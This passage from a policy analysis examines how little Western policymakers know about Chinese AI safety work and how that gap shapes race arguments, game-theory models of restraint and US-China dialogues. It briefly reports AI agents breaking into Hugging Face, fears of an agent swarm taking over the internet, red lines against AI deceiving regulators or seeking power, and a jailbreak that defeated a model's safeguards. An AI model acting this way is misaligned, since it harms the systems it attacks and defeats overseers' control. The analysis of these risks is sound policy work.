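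Readers can avoid many of these mistakes by reading a test's questions rather than relying on its name. A high "safety" score may mean that a model avoids forbidden statements about Taiwan, refuses to help make a pathogen or allows itself to be switched off. CAICT reported that Chinese evaluations focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones put more weight on frontier risks and malicious intentions. A Chinese model and an American one could therefore get the same safety score on tests that share no questions.

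## How the gap enters Western policy debate

Americans who oppose slowing down AI often give China as the reason. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, described their usual argument that if the United States slows down, China won't, and authoritarian AI will win. He called the argument "complete BS", but it has powerful supporters, including President Trump. Ignorance of Chinese safety work could matter here, because people who make the argument often add that China doesn't care about the risks.

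### What the argument assumes

The argument has four steps, and judging each one requires different knowledge.

| Step | What a reader would need to know |
|---|---|
| China is racing to build the most powerful AI | The aims of the Chinese government and of Chinese developers |
| China does not care about the risks | Chinese rules, research and company practice |
| China would not match American restraint | What Chinese leaders would do if Washington slowed down |
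| Restraint would therefore hand China the lead | How far ahead the United States is, and how Chinese companies keep up |

The first step combines the well-supported claim that Chinese leaders want to lead in AI with the weaker claim that they are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people at every kind of mental task. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025) cited Xi Jinping's remarks to the Politburo and argued that the party was mobilising vast resources to catch up with the United States and surpass it. But a country can pursue leadership in AI without racing to build AGI.

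*Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives evidence of both aims. China's latest five-year plan puts AI first among frontier technologies, and the government's AI Plus initiative promotes its use throughout the economy. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, presents the company as a research laboratory dedicated to AGI, and Moonshot and Zhipu have similar ambitions. This is good evidence that some Chinese companies are pursuing AGI and that the state wants to lead in AI generally, but weaker evidence of a state-run race to AGI.

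The second step is the easiest to check. It is too sweeping, although Chinese practice is uneven. Thorbecke reports that Zhipu conducted security reviews before releasing its GLM 5.3 model in stages, and that Alibaba did not release the more powerful version of its latest flagship for download. Alibaba's decision may have had a commercial motive. *2028* (2026), a policy paper Anthropic published in May, had already noted that Chinese laboratories were keeping their best models proprietary and that investors worried about how the companies would make money.

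Reading cannot settle the third step, because the American government has not publicly offered to slow down if China does the same, so Chinese leaders have not faced the choice. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, recently said that managing AI systems that improve themselves will require international cooperation, while Gao Wen, the government adviser, has put development first. A writer could cite either man to predict confidently what China would do, but neither of them makes that decision.

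The fourth step depends on how large the American lead is. In May, Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead, and thought tighter controls on chips and copying could extend the lead to between 12 and 24 months. A three-month delay would matter much less with a two-year lead than with a lead of a few months. Anthropic also argued that Chinese companies keep up partly through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. If so, a slowdown in the United States would leave them with less to copy, so they could still catch up but would find it harder to overtake American companies.

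Many people who make the argument also believe that the first country to build AGI would gain a permanent strategic advantage. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* lists this belief among the concerns behind Washington's strategy, and Transformer reports that it partly motivated the Biden administration's restrictions on chip exports. Because the belief is about what AI can do, learning more about China would do little to confirm or refute it.

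### The call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the top recommendation in the annual report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. The commission asked Congress to authorise and fund multiyear government contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give the AI industry's supplies the top priority rating for defence orders.

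The key findings in USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter containing the recommendation, make China sound less formidable. The commissioners wrote that China was advancing rapidly in AI and developing it for military use, but with "mixed success" in important areas. They judged the United States to be ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. None of the key findings states that China had a programme to build AGI.

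One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, nevertheless told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, Lovely searched the 793-page report for evidence on the day it came out and found only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States build it. He also complained that Reuters had printed Helberg's claim unchallenged in a 300-word story, which far more people would read than the report.

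Lovely found mistakes about American AI too. The commission's staff referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and described OpenAI as a closed model when it is a company. They defined AGI both as AI that is "as good as" people and as AI that would outperform the smartest people at every task, so the programme's goal is unclear. These errors suggest that the drafters lacked technical expertise, and knowing more about China would not have fixed that.

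Lovely's evidence about Chinese intentions is also limited. He cites China's 2017 AI plan, which aimed for an industry worth one trillion yuan by 2030. That target looks more like ordinary industrial growth than a bid for superintelligence, but the plan predates ChatGPT by five years, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted in 2024. His stronger evidence is the party's July 2024 decision to set up a system for supervising AI safety. That decision was public four months before the commission reported, and anyone judging whether China cared about the risks should have considered it.

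Lovely compares the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. Later intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens. The comparison is useful, but analysts can count missiles more easily than they can establish whether a government intends to build AGI. Even a complete search of Chinese documents might not answer that question.

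The commission could also have defended its recommendation without showing that China was racing. The chapter's abstract argues that whichever country leads in technologies with first-mover advantages will "tip the balance of power in its favor". On that view, the United States should want to build AGI first whatever China is doing. But China's intentions still affect how fast it needs to move. If no rival is close behind or trying to build AGI, the United States can take time over safety and still be first.

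Axios (2025) found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, so the recommendation had a receptive audience. But the commission only advises Congress. A Chinese reader who mistook its proposal for American policy would be making the same error as an American who mistook a draft law by Chinese scholars for a government bill.

### The September 2026 exchange

On 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed slowing the growth of AI capabilities to give safety work time to catch up. Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. His second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and he feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

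His plan had three parts:

1. Each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it, with access similar to that of employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verifying compliance seriously.

Only the third part required China's agreement, so the claim that China would not slow down is a direct objection only to that part. It also matters for the second part if Chinese companies could catch up while those in democracies held back. Amodei's answer was to preserve the American lead. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes the essay's request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China".

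Elon Musk and Sam Altman publicly agreed with Amodei, but Trump did not. The next day, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (ABC7 San Francisco, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". Leavy's column *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026) praised Trump's instincts.

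China's foreign ministry responded the day after Trump spoke, so its reaction cannot explain Trump's. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that a journalist asked ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about Amodei's essay. Guo said that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. His quoted remarks do not mention a slowdown. The essay also described a Chinese lead as a "grave danger" and urged restrictions on China's chip supply, so he may have been objecting to those passages.

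The story lost some details as it spread. Stan's headline attributes the phrase "Cold War script" to Beijing, but the Associated Press traced a nearly identical phrase to the *Global Times* editorial. The foreign ministry's wording was milder. TC260's third framework, with its warnings about loss of control, also came out on 14 September. The Associated Press story mentioned the state security minister's article but not the framework, which may have appeared too late to include.

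The record of this exchange shows only that Beijing rejected a proposal to slow down that would also have kept it behind. A Western reader could easily draw the broader conclusion that Beijing refused because it thought the dangers were imaginary. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. China's response to Amodei does not show how it would answer an offer of equal restraint, which its officials might well refuse too.

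Better information about China would probably not have changed Trump's mind. Someone who thinks the dangers "won't happen" has no reason to slow down, even if China would do the same. Such information might have mattered more to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who said that AI needed "some guardrails" but feared losing America's edge over China. Legislators like him accept the risk and hesitate partly because of what they expect China to do. Evidence that Beijing was imposing its own limits could ease that worry, provided the limits applied to the most capable models and Chinese companies obeyed them.

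### Overrating Chinese abilities and promises

Ignorance can make China look stronger than it is, as well as more careless. In 2019 Ding found that Western observers overrated Chinese technology companies because few had read Chinese accounts of the companies' weaknesses. Someone who believes China is about to overtake the United States is likely to think restraint is dangerous. But correcting the mistake would not necessarily help cooperation, since Americans who learned that China was far behind might decide they did not need an agreement with it.

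Supporters of cooperation also make mistakes. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the risks of AI, hoped that Chinese developers would also conclude that AI "has to be done in a measured manner". If they did, he said, it "should be easy to cooperate" on slowing down. But the Chinese government would also have to agree, and the two countries would need some way to detect cheating.

Thorbecke similarly takes TC260's attention to loss of control as a sign that policymakers in both countries seem to agree about some of the biggest dangers, although TC260 still puts innovation first. Her appeal to the party's own interest in staying in control is stronger, because it does not depend on Chinese officials meaning what they say to foreigners.

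It is also easy to read too much into China's silence. Lovely wrote that only one superpower had a government commission publicly calling for a militarised race to superintelligence, "and it's not China". The absence of a similar Chinese document is weak evidence about China's plans, because Chinese officials have less need than American commissioners to win over a legislature in public.

### Hawks who know China well

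Some Americans oppose cooperation with China despite knowing a great deal about the country. Remler, who wrote the June 2026 CNAS report, used to lead AI policy in a State Department office. He consulted dozens of experts and drew on Chinese laws, government plans and an analysis of military procurement. In that analysis, 70% of the organisations that won AI-related military contracts in 2023 and 2024 were companies that did not report state ownership.

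Remler also used Chinese safety research. His comparison of Chinese and American models' hacking abilities includes scores from evaluations by Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation. He used the comparison to argue that Chinese models could soon help attackers carry out complex operations, and that Americans might be unable to stop them because anyone can run the models privately. Concordia AI's results thus reached Washington and strengthened the case for treating Chinese AI as a threat.

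His main argument is that a Chinese company has no legal basis or political space to refuse the Communist Party's requests. The party tolerates no independent centres of power, he writes, and a 2017 law requires every Chinese organisation to assist the intelligence services. If he is right, a safety promise from Tencent or DeepSeek holds only as long as the party lets the company keep it. Translating more company policies into English would not answer this objection.

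Remler goes too far when he describes Chinese AI governance as "an instrument of political control" rather than safety in the Western sense. He notes that the 2025 edition of TC260's framework listed "challenges to existing social order" as a risk, but that edition also made preventing loss of control a governing principle. He calls support for cooperating with Beijing on shared risks "willfully ignorant" of how the party uses AI safety. Yet one of the main risks that supporters of cooperation have in mind is uncontrolled AI, which he largely leaves to other researchers while he concentrates on dangers that come from party rule.

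He agrees with those supporters that the West knows too little. He complains that Western researchers' "fixation on U.S. frontier systems" has created an "analytical vacuum", and most of his six recommendations would produce more information. The Commerce Department, for example, would assess the national security risks of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release and report on China's AI industry twice a year. Such reports would narrow the gap, but officials would be looking mainly for threats and might pay little attention to Chinese work on preventing loss of control.

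Anthropic also knows about Chinese safety work and takes a hard line on China. In *2028*, it acknowledged that more researchers in China's laboratories and policy circles were worried about safety. But it argued that practice lagged behind, since only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. American government testers had also found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when they used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic supported talks with Chinese experts but thought they would go best if the United States had a large lead in AI.

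Ding knows China at least as well and reached a different conclusion. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he disputed seven of the paper's assumptions, of which three are mainly about China:

- **Adoption:** Anthropic assumed that if Chinese models came close to American ones, China would put them to use faster. Ding replied that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, and that China's armed forces make less efficient use of civilian technology.
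- **Government access:** Anthropic assumed that the party would have been first to use a Chinese model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview. Ding saw "some validity" in this, because Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might apply, but cited a study that found the rules ambiguous.
- **Copying:** Anthropic assumed that Chinese laboratories depend on large-scale distillation. Ding mostly criticised the breadth of its language on the subject, without showing how much the laboratories copy.

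The other four assumptions are that powerful AI will arrive within about two years, that it will spread almost immediately, that only two futures are possible, and that a close race would make developers less careful. Experts on Chinese policy have no advantage in judging most of these. Ding's doubts about timing look weaker than they did in May, since Amodei reported in September that AI had sped up drastically over the summer. His point about adoption has held up better, because armies and businesses can be slow to use even a very capable model.

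Ding and Remler disagree less about the facts than their conclusions suggest. Remler accepts that practical friction slows the Chinese military's use of commercial AI, but puts more weight on the party's legal power over companies, while Ding puts more weight on how poorly the system works in practice. Even if they had read all the same sources, they could still disagree about how much risk the United States should accept.

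### Whether information changes policy views

Remler and Anthropic show that people can learn about Chinese safety work and still favour a hard line. But both had thought about China for years and had settled views, so they are weak evidence of how less informed people would react. A legislator who has never heard of TC260 might respond differently to the same facts.

A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), cites a study which found that describing adversaries negatively makes people more resistant to cooperating with them against common threats. The letter's writer, a freelance policy adviser, used the study to criticise Amodei's description of China as authoritarian and dangerous. This is indirect evidence about the information gap, because the study tested hostile descriptions, and facts about safety work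 might have a different effect. The study also concerned the public, as the writer acknowledged, whereas political leaders make the decisions.

Researchers could test the question with an experiment on congressional staff. One group would read a short briefing on China's AI safety rules and its companies' safety testing, while another would read about an unrelated subject. Both groups would then say whether they supported each of three policies: a joint slowdown, shared safety tests and tighter chip controls. The researchers would need to ask again some months later, because the briefing could change answers that day but be forgotten before the next vote.

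The choice of facts would matter as much as the amount. A briefing on TC260's warnings about loss of control might make staff more willing to negotiate, while one on DeepSeek's weak safeguards might make them more afraid of China. A fair briefing would include both, and some readers might then support both shared safety tests and tighter chip controls.

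## When better information makes cooperation more likely

The United States can keep racing because it believes China will not slow down, even if that belief is false. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows how this can happen and how much evidence it takes to change the outcome. Some game theory results also suggest that learning more about a rival can make a race more dangerous.

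### A game of mutual restraint

Imagine that the United States and China must each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to restrain their AI developers or let them race. Restraint here means moving slowly enough to test each new system properly. Each side values the four possible outcomes as follows:

| Own choice | Other side restrains | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
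| Race | 3 | 2 |

Each side's best outcome is mutual restraint, because it makes a disaster less likely, and its worst is to restrain itself alone and fall behind. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's example of two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. The numbers are invented, but their order matters. A side that was certain the other would restrain itself would do the same, because restraint would then give it 4 instead of 3.

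Neither side can be certain what the other will do, so let p be the probability that the other restrains. Restraint is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if p is above 2/3. A government that thinks its rival has a 60% chance of restraining will race, even though it would prefer that neither did.

*Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, a survey by Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), gives the general rule. In their version, each player is either "normal", with preferences like those in the table, or "bad", and always hostile. Mutual peace is worth 1 and mutual conflict 0. If g is the value of being hostile alone and l is the loss from being peaceful alone, peace is possible only when neither side puts the chance that the other is bad above (1 − g)/(1 − g + l). The payoffs above convert to g = 0.5 and l = 1, so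 the limit is 1/3, which is the earlier threshold expressed as the chance that the other side is bad.

Even complete trust does not guarantee cooperation. If each side expects the other to race, both will race, and neither could do better by changing only its own choice. Better information can therefore make mutual restraint possible without causing it.

### How one side's ignorance affects both

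Now suppose the United States knows little about Chinese safety work and puts the chance of Chinese restraint at 0.4. Its expected payoff is 1.6 from restraint and 2.4 from racing, so it races. China is well informed and knows that the United States would prefer mutual restraint, but it also foresees that the Americans will race out of distrust. China would then get 0 from restraint and 2 from racing, so it races too. Each side gets 2 when both could have had 4. American officials then see China racing, as they expected, and may conclude that their distrust was justified.

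Acemoglu and Wolitzky likewise prove that, in their model, too much mistrust on one side is enough to make conflict the only stable outcome. China's choice in the example depends on a second-order belief, a belief about what someone else believes. Chinese specialists who follow Western debate closely will learn how many Americans distrust China. This knowledge can't make up for American ignorance, and it gives them a reason to expect conflict.

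Private reading might not solve the problem either. If American officials studied Chinese standards and raised their estimate of the chance that China would show restraint to 0.9, but China did not know this, China would still expect the United States to race and would race itself. Officials who realised this would have to lower their estimate again. The two sides need something close to common knowledge, which means that each is willing to hold back, knows that the other is willing, knows that the other knows this, and so on. A public commitment creates this more easily than a confidential briefing.

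Acemoglu and Wolitzky find a similar difference when players meet repeatedly and sometimes mistake a peaceful action for a hostile one. Two normal players eventually learn to trust each other if both can see when a mistake has happened, but a single mistake can lead to permanent conflict if only the player who made it knows what they thought they saw.

Acting in turn can make cooperation easier. Suppose the United States moves first. If it races, China races too, and the United States earns 2. If it shows restraint, it earns 4 if China is willing to follow and 0 if not. The United States then needs to be only 50% confident that China is willing to follow. If China might mistake restraint for racing, the required confidence rises, to about 56% when the chance of a mistake is 10%. Once that chance passes 25%, moving first requires more confidence than choosing at the same time. The calculation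 also assumes that China would always notice if the United States raced, which is doubtful because a company can train an AI model in secret.

### How much evidence would change the belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how far new information should move the American estimate. Call a rival "serious" if it would restrain when it expected the other side to do so. An American official who starts at 0.4 reads a Chinese policy document about loss of control. The official thinks a serious government would publish such a document with probability 0.8, and an unserious one with probability 0.4, perhaps to improve its image. The new estimate is

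(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.32 / 0.56 ≈ 0.57

This is below 2/3, so the official is better informed but still chooses to race. It would be enough to justify restraining first if the chance of China misreading the move were below about 12%.

Suppose the official instead learns that China has let foreign inspectors into its largest data centres. A serious government might do this with probability 0.8 and an unserious one with probability 0.1. The estimate then rises from 0.4 to 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.06), or about 0.84, well above the threshold. A serious government is equally likely to produce either piece of evidence, but the inspections are more persuasive because an unserious government would seldom allow them. To raise an estimate of 0.4 above the threshold, a serious government must be more than three times as likely as an unserious one to produce the evidence.

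Several weak pieces of evidence can add up. Two documents like the first would raise the estimate to about 0.73, but only if they were independent. The regulator that directed TC260's framework also helped issue the guidelines for AI agents. The two documents may therefore reflect a single decision, in which case counting them separately would exaggerate the evidence.

The information gap can also distort the estimate when a reader finds nothing. A reader who searched everything China had published and found no document of the first kind should lower the estimate from 0.4 to about 0.18. But if the search was in English and would have found only a quarter of such documents, the estimate should fall only to about 0.37. A reader who forgets how little the search covered will take the lack of results as stronger evidence of Chinese indifference than it is.

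An estimate of 0.84 is only the probability that China is serious, and a serious China would still race if it expected the United States to. For the overall chance of restraint to exceed 2/3, the official must also be about 79% confident that a serious China would trust the United States enough to show restraint.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Governments could try to solve the problem by telling each other what they intend. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines why this often fails. Wars are costly, so two rational governments should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Not knowing the other side's strength or resolve doesn't fully explain why they fail to find one, because they could ask. German leaders in 1914, for example, could have asked Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia.

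Fearon's answer is that governments have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. A state that wants a better deal will exaggerate its willingness to fight, so its rival cannot trust what it says. In his bargaining model, an announcement changes neither the rival's demands nor the risk of war if the state loses nothing by making it. Economists call such announcements cheap talk.

In the assurance game, each government is tempted to exaggerate its willingness to show restraint, because it does better if the other shows restraint, whatever it plans to do itself. Even an unserious government would therefore promise restraint. If serious and unserious governments would each make the promise with probability 0.9, hearing it leaves the estimated probability that the government is serious at 0.4.

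Fearon's private information is an information asymmetry in the economist's strict sense, so translating more Chinese documents would not remove it.

A signal is more informative if sending it would hurt an unserious government more than a serious one. The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed this idea in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), which discusses how Mikhail Gorbachev reassured the West at the end of the Cold War. Kydd found that trustworthy governments can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation.

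His model has two rounds, a smaller decision followed by the main one. The payoffs above can illustrate it if an unserious government values racing alone at 4 and mutual restraint at 3, the reverse of a serious one. The first decision might be a short pause in one dangerous kind of research, with stakes three-quarters as large as those of the main decision. Each side initially puts the chance that the other is serious at 0.4. Serious governments show restraint in the main round only if both sides did so in the first.

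| Type of government | Average total if it restrains first | Average total if it races first |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Unserious | 3.7 | 4.1 |

Only a serious government gains by restraining in the first round, so restraint shows that a government is serious. With these payoffs, the method works when the stakes of the first decision are between 50% and 100% of those of the main one. If they are lower, an unserious government will restrain to deceive its rival, and if they are higher, a serious one won't take the risk. Kydd argued that a suitable first step always exists, however little the two sides trust each other.

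People are harder to reassure than the model predicts. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, had 321 participants, almost all of them undergraduates, play a similar game for money. When the first round had low stakes, fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves came from players who really preferred cooperation. At the highest stakes the share was nearly 85%, so higher stakes made cooperation a more reliable signal, as Kydd expected. But when players began with only a one-in-three chance of facing a cooperative partner, pairs in which both players preferred cooperation still failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time at intermediate stakes.

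Students playing for small sums may behave differently from governments with expert advisers. But if initial trust matters this much in practice, information that raises trust modestly could be useful even if it isn't enough to justify restraint by itself. A landscape report might raise trust this way, although publishing one is too easy to be a strong signal.

An expensive safety measure is weak evidence of a government's intentions if a company has commercial reasons to take it anyway. A Chinese company might pay for thorough safety tests because foreign customers demand them, whether or not its government was willing to slow down. Delaying a profitable model at the government's request would be better evidence, unless the company had a commercial reason to wait.

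### Knowing how capable a rival is

Information about capabilities can have the opposite effect from information that builds trust. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

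A safe success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them. At e = 1 a team considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. For two teams, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Probability of disaster | e = 1, µ = 2 | e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
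|---|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 1 − µ/(2e), or 0 if µ is at least 2e | 0 | 0.50 |
| Only its own | 1 − 2µ/(3(1 + e)), if µ is at most 1 + e | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Both teams' | 1 − µ/(3e), plus (µ − e)³/(3eµ²) if µ exceeds e | 0.42 | 0.67 |

In the first example, each step towards fuller information raises the risk. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak. Once both capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever its rival is close behind, even if both teams are strong. In the second example, where enmity is lower and cutting corners matters more, full information is safer than knowing only one's own capability. It is still safest for teams to know neither capability, but a team can hardly avoid learning its own as it builds more advanced systems.

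Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to this model. Two states again trade safety for speed, but the one with the higher score does not always win. If the scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

Here e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50. If m is infinite, the state with the higher score always wins, as Armstrong and colleagues assumed.

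This changes their conclusion about public information. States that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they find they are far apart, but both neglect safety if they find they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main simulation, which assumed high enmity, public information was safer than private information until m reached about 6, and more dangerous above that. Greater decisiveness usually increased the risk whatever the states knew.

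Information about a rival can slow a race or speed it up, as the Cold War illustrates. Credible information about the small Soviet arsenal might have prevented the American rush to build missiles during the missile gap. But the public launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 showed Americans that they had a close rival and made them speed up their own space programme.

AI may be moving towards the more dangerous case. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as developers grow surer of what will work. AI that helps build its successors could also turn a small lead into a large one. If so, a precise public estimate that Chinese models were only three months behind could make both countries less careful. Withholding the estimate might achieve little, because anyone can download and test many Chinese models.

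### Where the models do not fit

In both race models, each competitor knows what its rivals want, and only their capabilities are uncertain. The warning about too much information therefore applies to benchmark scores and chip supplies. It doesn't show that Americans would be safer if they knew less about Chinese safety tests or the Chinese government's willingness to restrain companies. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements.

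A single document often contains several kinds of information, which can affect cooperation differently. Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek covered the model's hacking abilities, which could intensify a race, and its weak safeguards, which could reduce trust. It also showed that the company was willing to let outsiders publish unflattering results, which could increase trust. Better information helps cooperation only when the truth is more encouraging than what people believed. If China really were unserious about AI safety, accurate information would rightly persuade the United States not to restrain itself alone.

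The assurance game also assumes that both governments prefer mutual restraint to winning. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) offers some theoretical support for this, finding that companies facing a high enough risk of disaster would stop if and only if their rivals did. But when they can't monitor each other well, they enter a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that the other will stop first.

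A government might instead value winning above all else. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes a "winner's advantage" that ranges from nothing to winner-takes-all. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3 in the table above, a government would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. Trump's remarks in September suggest that he sees the race this way, but evidence about the dangers of AI could still change the payoffs. If a government came to fear a race so much that mutual racing was worth 1 instead of 2, with the other payoffs as in the table, it would need only 50% confidence that its rival would hold back.

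Intentions can also change. Fearon's second explanation for war is the commitment problem, in which a state would later have reason to break an agreement. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* considers this a greater danger than private information in the period before one state develops superintelligence. China or the United States might sincerely favour restraint this year and abandon it after a breakthrough. The assurance game has a single decision, but real restraint would have to last through many new AI models.

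Finally, the games treat each country as one player with one set of beliefs. In practice, the officials who decide American policy may never hear what an engineer at OpenAI learned from reading TC260's framework.

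## Scientific dialogues and government talks

Much of what each country wants to know about the other's plans for AI is unpublished, so people have to ask. Diplomats classify these talks by who takes part. In Track 1 talks, officials speak for their governments. In Track 2 talks, private experts, such as scientists, company staff and retired officials, speak only for themselves. Track 1.5 talks mix private experts with serving officials, who usually attend in a personal capacity.

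| Kind of talk | What people can learn from it | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Track 2 | Technical detail, frank opinions, what the other side means by its terms | Participants may have no influence on officials, and few outsiders hear what they learned |
| Track 1.5 | How officials might react to a proposal | Officials may repeat approved positions or stay away when relations are bad |
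| Track 1 | What a government will commit itself to | Speakers follow instructions and may not know the technology |

### Talks between private experts

In 2019 the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and a Tsinghua University centre led by Fu Ying began Track 2 talks on AI and national security. Participants later published a shared glossary of AI terms. The glossary is modest but useful, because "loss of control" can mean either a misbehaving software agent or the end of human rule. People who argue over a definition in person also learn why the other side wanted different words, which the finished glossary doesn't show.

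Private experts cannot speak for their governments, so Concordia AI's delegation could offer American researchers only an informed guess about whether China would match a slowdown. Participants in such meetings also usually promise not to quote each other, so a few well-connected Westerners may learn a great deal about China that their colleagues never hear.

Some of what people say in private reaches the public. Soon after the Washington summit of September 2026, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, interviewed a former OpenAI engineer, California state senator Jerry McNerney and leading participants in Track 2 talks. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a reprint of the resulting article, describes the prospects for cooperation as better than a few months earlier. McNerney suggested that California could begin building trust with China while Washington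 moved slowly. Chinese readers could easily overestimate what California can do, because American states cannot sign treaties or lift export controls.

Some former American officials support talks because the talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). This argument may persuade sceptics in Congress, but it also gives Chinese participants a reason to say less.

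### What scientists have agreed on

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the best-known Track 2 meetings on frontier risk. Senior Chinese and Western scientists first met in England in October 2023, and later in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. In Beijing, in March 2024, participants including Andrew Yao and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval
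- take actions that unduly increase its power
- help people design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own
- deceive its designers or regulators about whether it could do any of these things

These red lines are specific enough to show that the signatories had the same dangers in mind, which the word *anquan* alone would not show. They do not show how many other scientists agree with the signatories, because the organisers invite people who already take the risks seriously. The signatories also had no power to enforce the red lines. The deception and self-acceleration that TC260 described in September 2026 suggest that companies were already close to crossing at least two of them.

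At the Venice meeting in September 2024, the scientists proposed that national authorities agree on model registration, incident reporting and emergency plans. Two years later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The scientists may have helped spread the idea, but officials already had an older model in the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963.

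Chinese experts also take part in the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, and China is among the countries that have named members of its advisory panel. The report assesses evidence without recommending policies, so a Chinese expert can accept its account of the dangers without endorsing an American plan for dealing with them. But it relies largely on published research, so unpublished Chinese tests cannot appear in it, and standards available only in Chinese are easy to overlook. Chinese readers probably learn more about Western research from the report than Western readers learn about China.

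### Finding a counterpart

Officials need to know whom to contact in another country before they can compare safety tests with it. Britain and the United States each had a counterpart in the other country after they announced safety institutes in November 2023, but China did not name one for more than a year.

The IAPS review of 2024 tried to solve this problem. Its authors started from the work that safety institutes do, such as testing models, researching safety, developing standards and dealing with foreign partners. They then searched open sources for Chinese institutions with government links that did similar work. They found several partial matches, including the following:

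| Chinese body | Closest match to a safety institute's work | What a foreign institute could discuss with it |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Technical research and test design | How to measure dangerous abilities |
| CAICT | Testing models | Test procedures and results |
| TC260 | Standards and guidance | Definitions of risk and safety requirements |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | International cooperation | Scientific meetings and exchanges |

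British engineers who wanted to compare tests for biological risk would do best to start in Shanghai, while those working on standards would need to contact TC260. Neither group could assume that one Chinese body knew what another had agreed to, or that any of them spoke for the government. An American institute would also have had to justify to its superiors a meeting with an industry ministry think tank or a laboratory that builds advanced models.

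The review's method suits the problem because an institution's work is easier to check than its title. But open sources reveal less about influence, so a search of websites and papers could miss an obscure office with access to a vice-premier, which might be a better partner than a famous laboratory. CnAISDA later gave foreigners a single point of contact, but it did not bring testing under one team.

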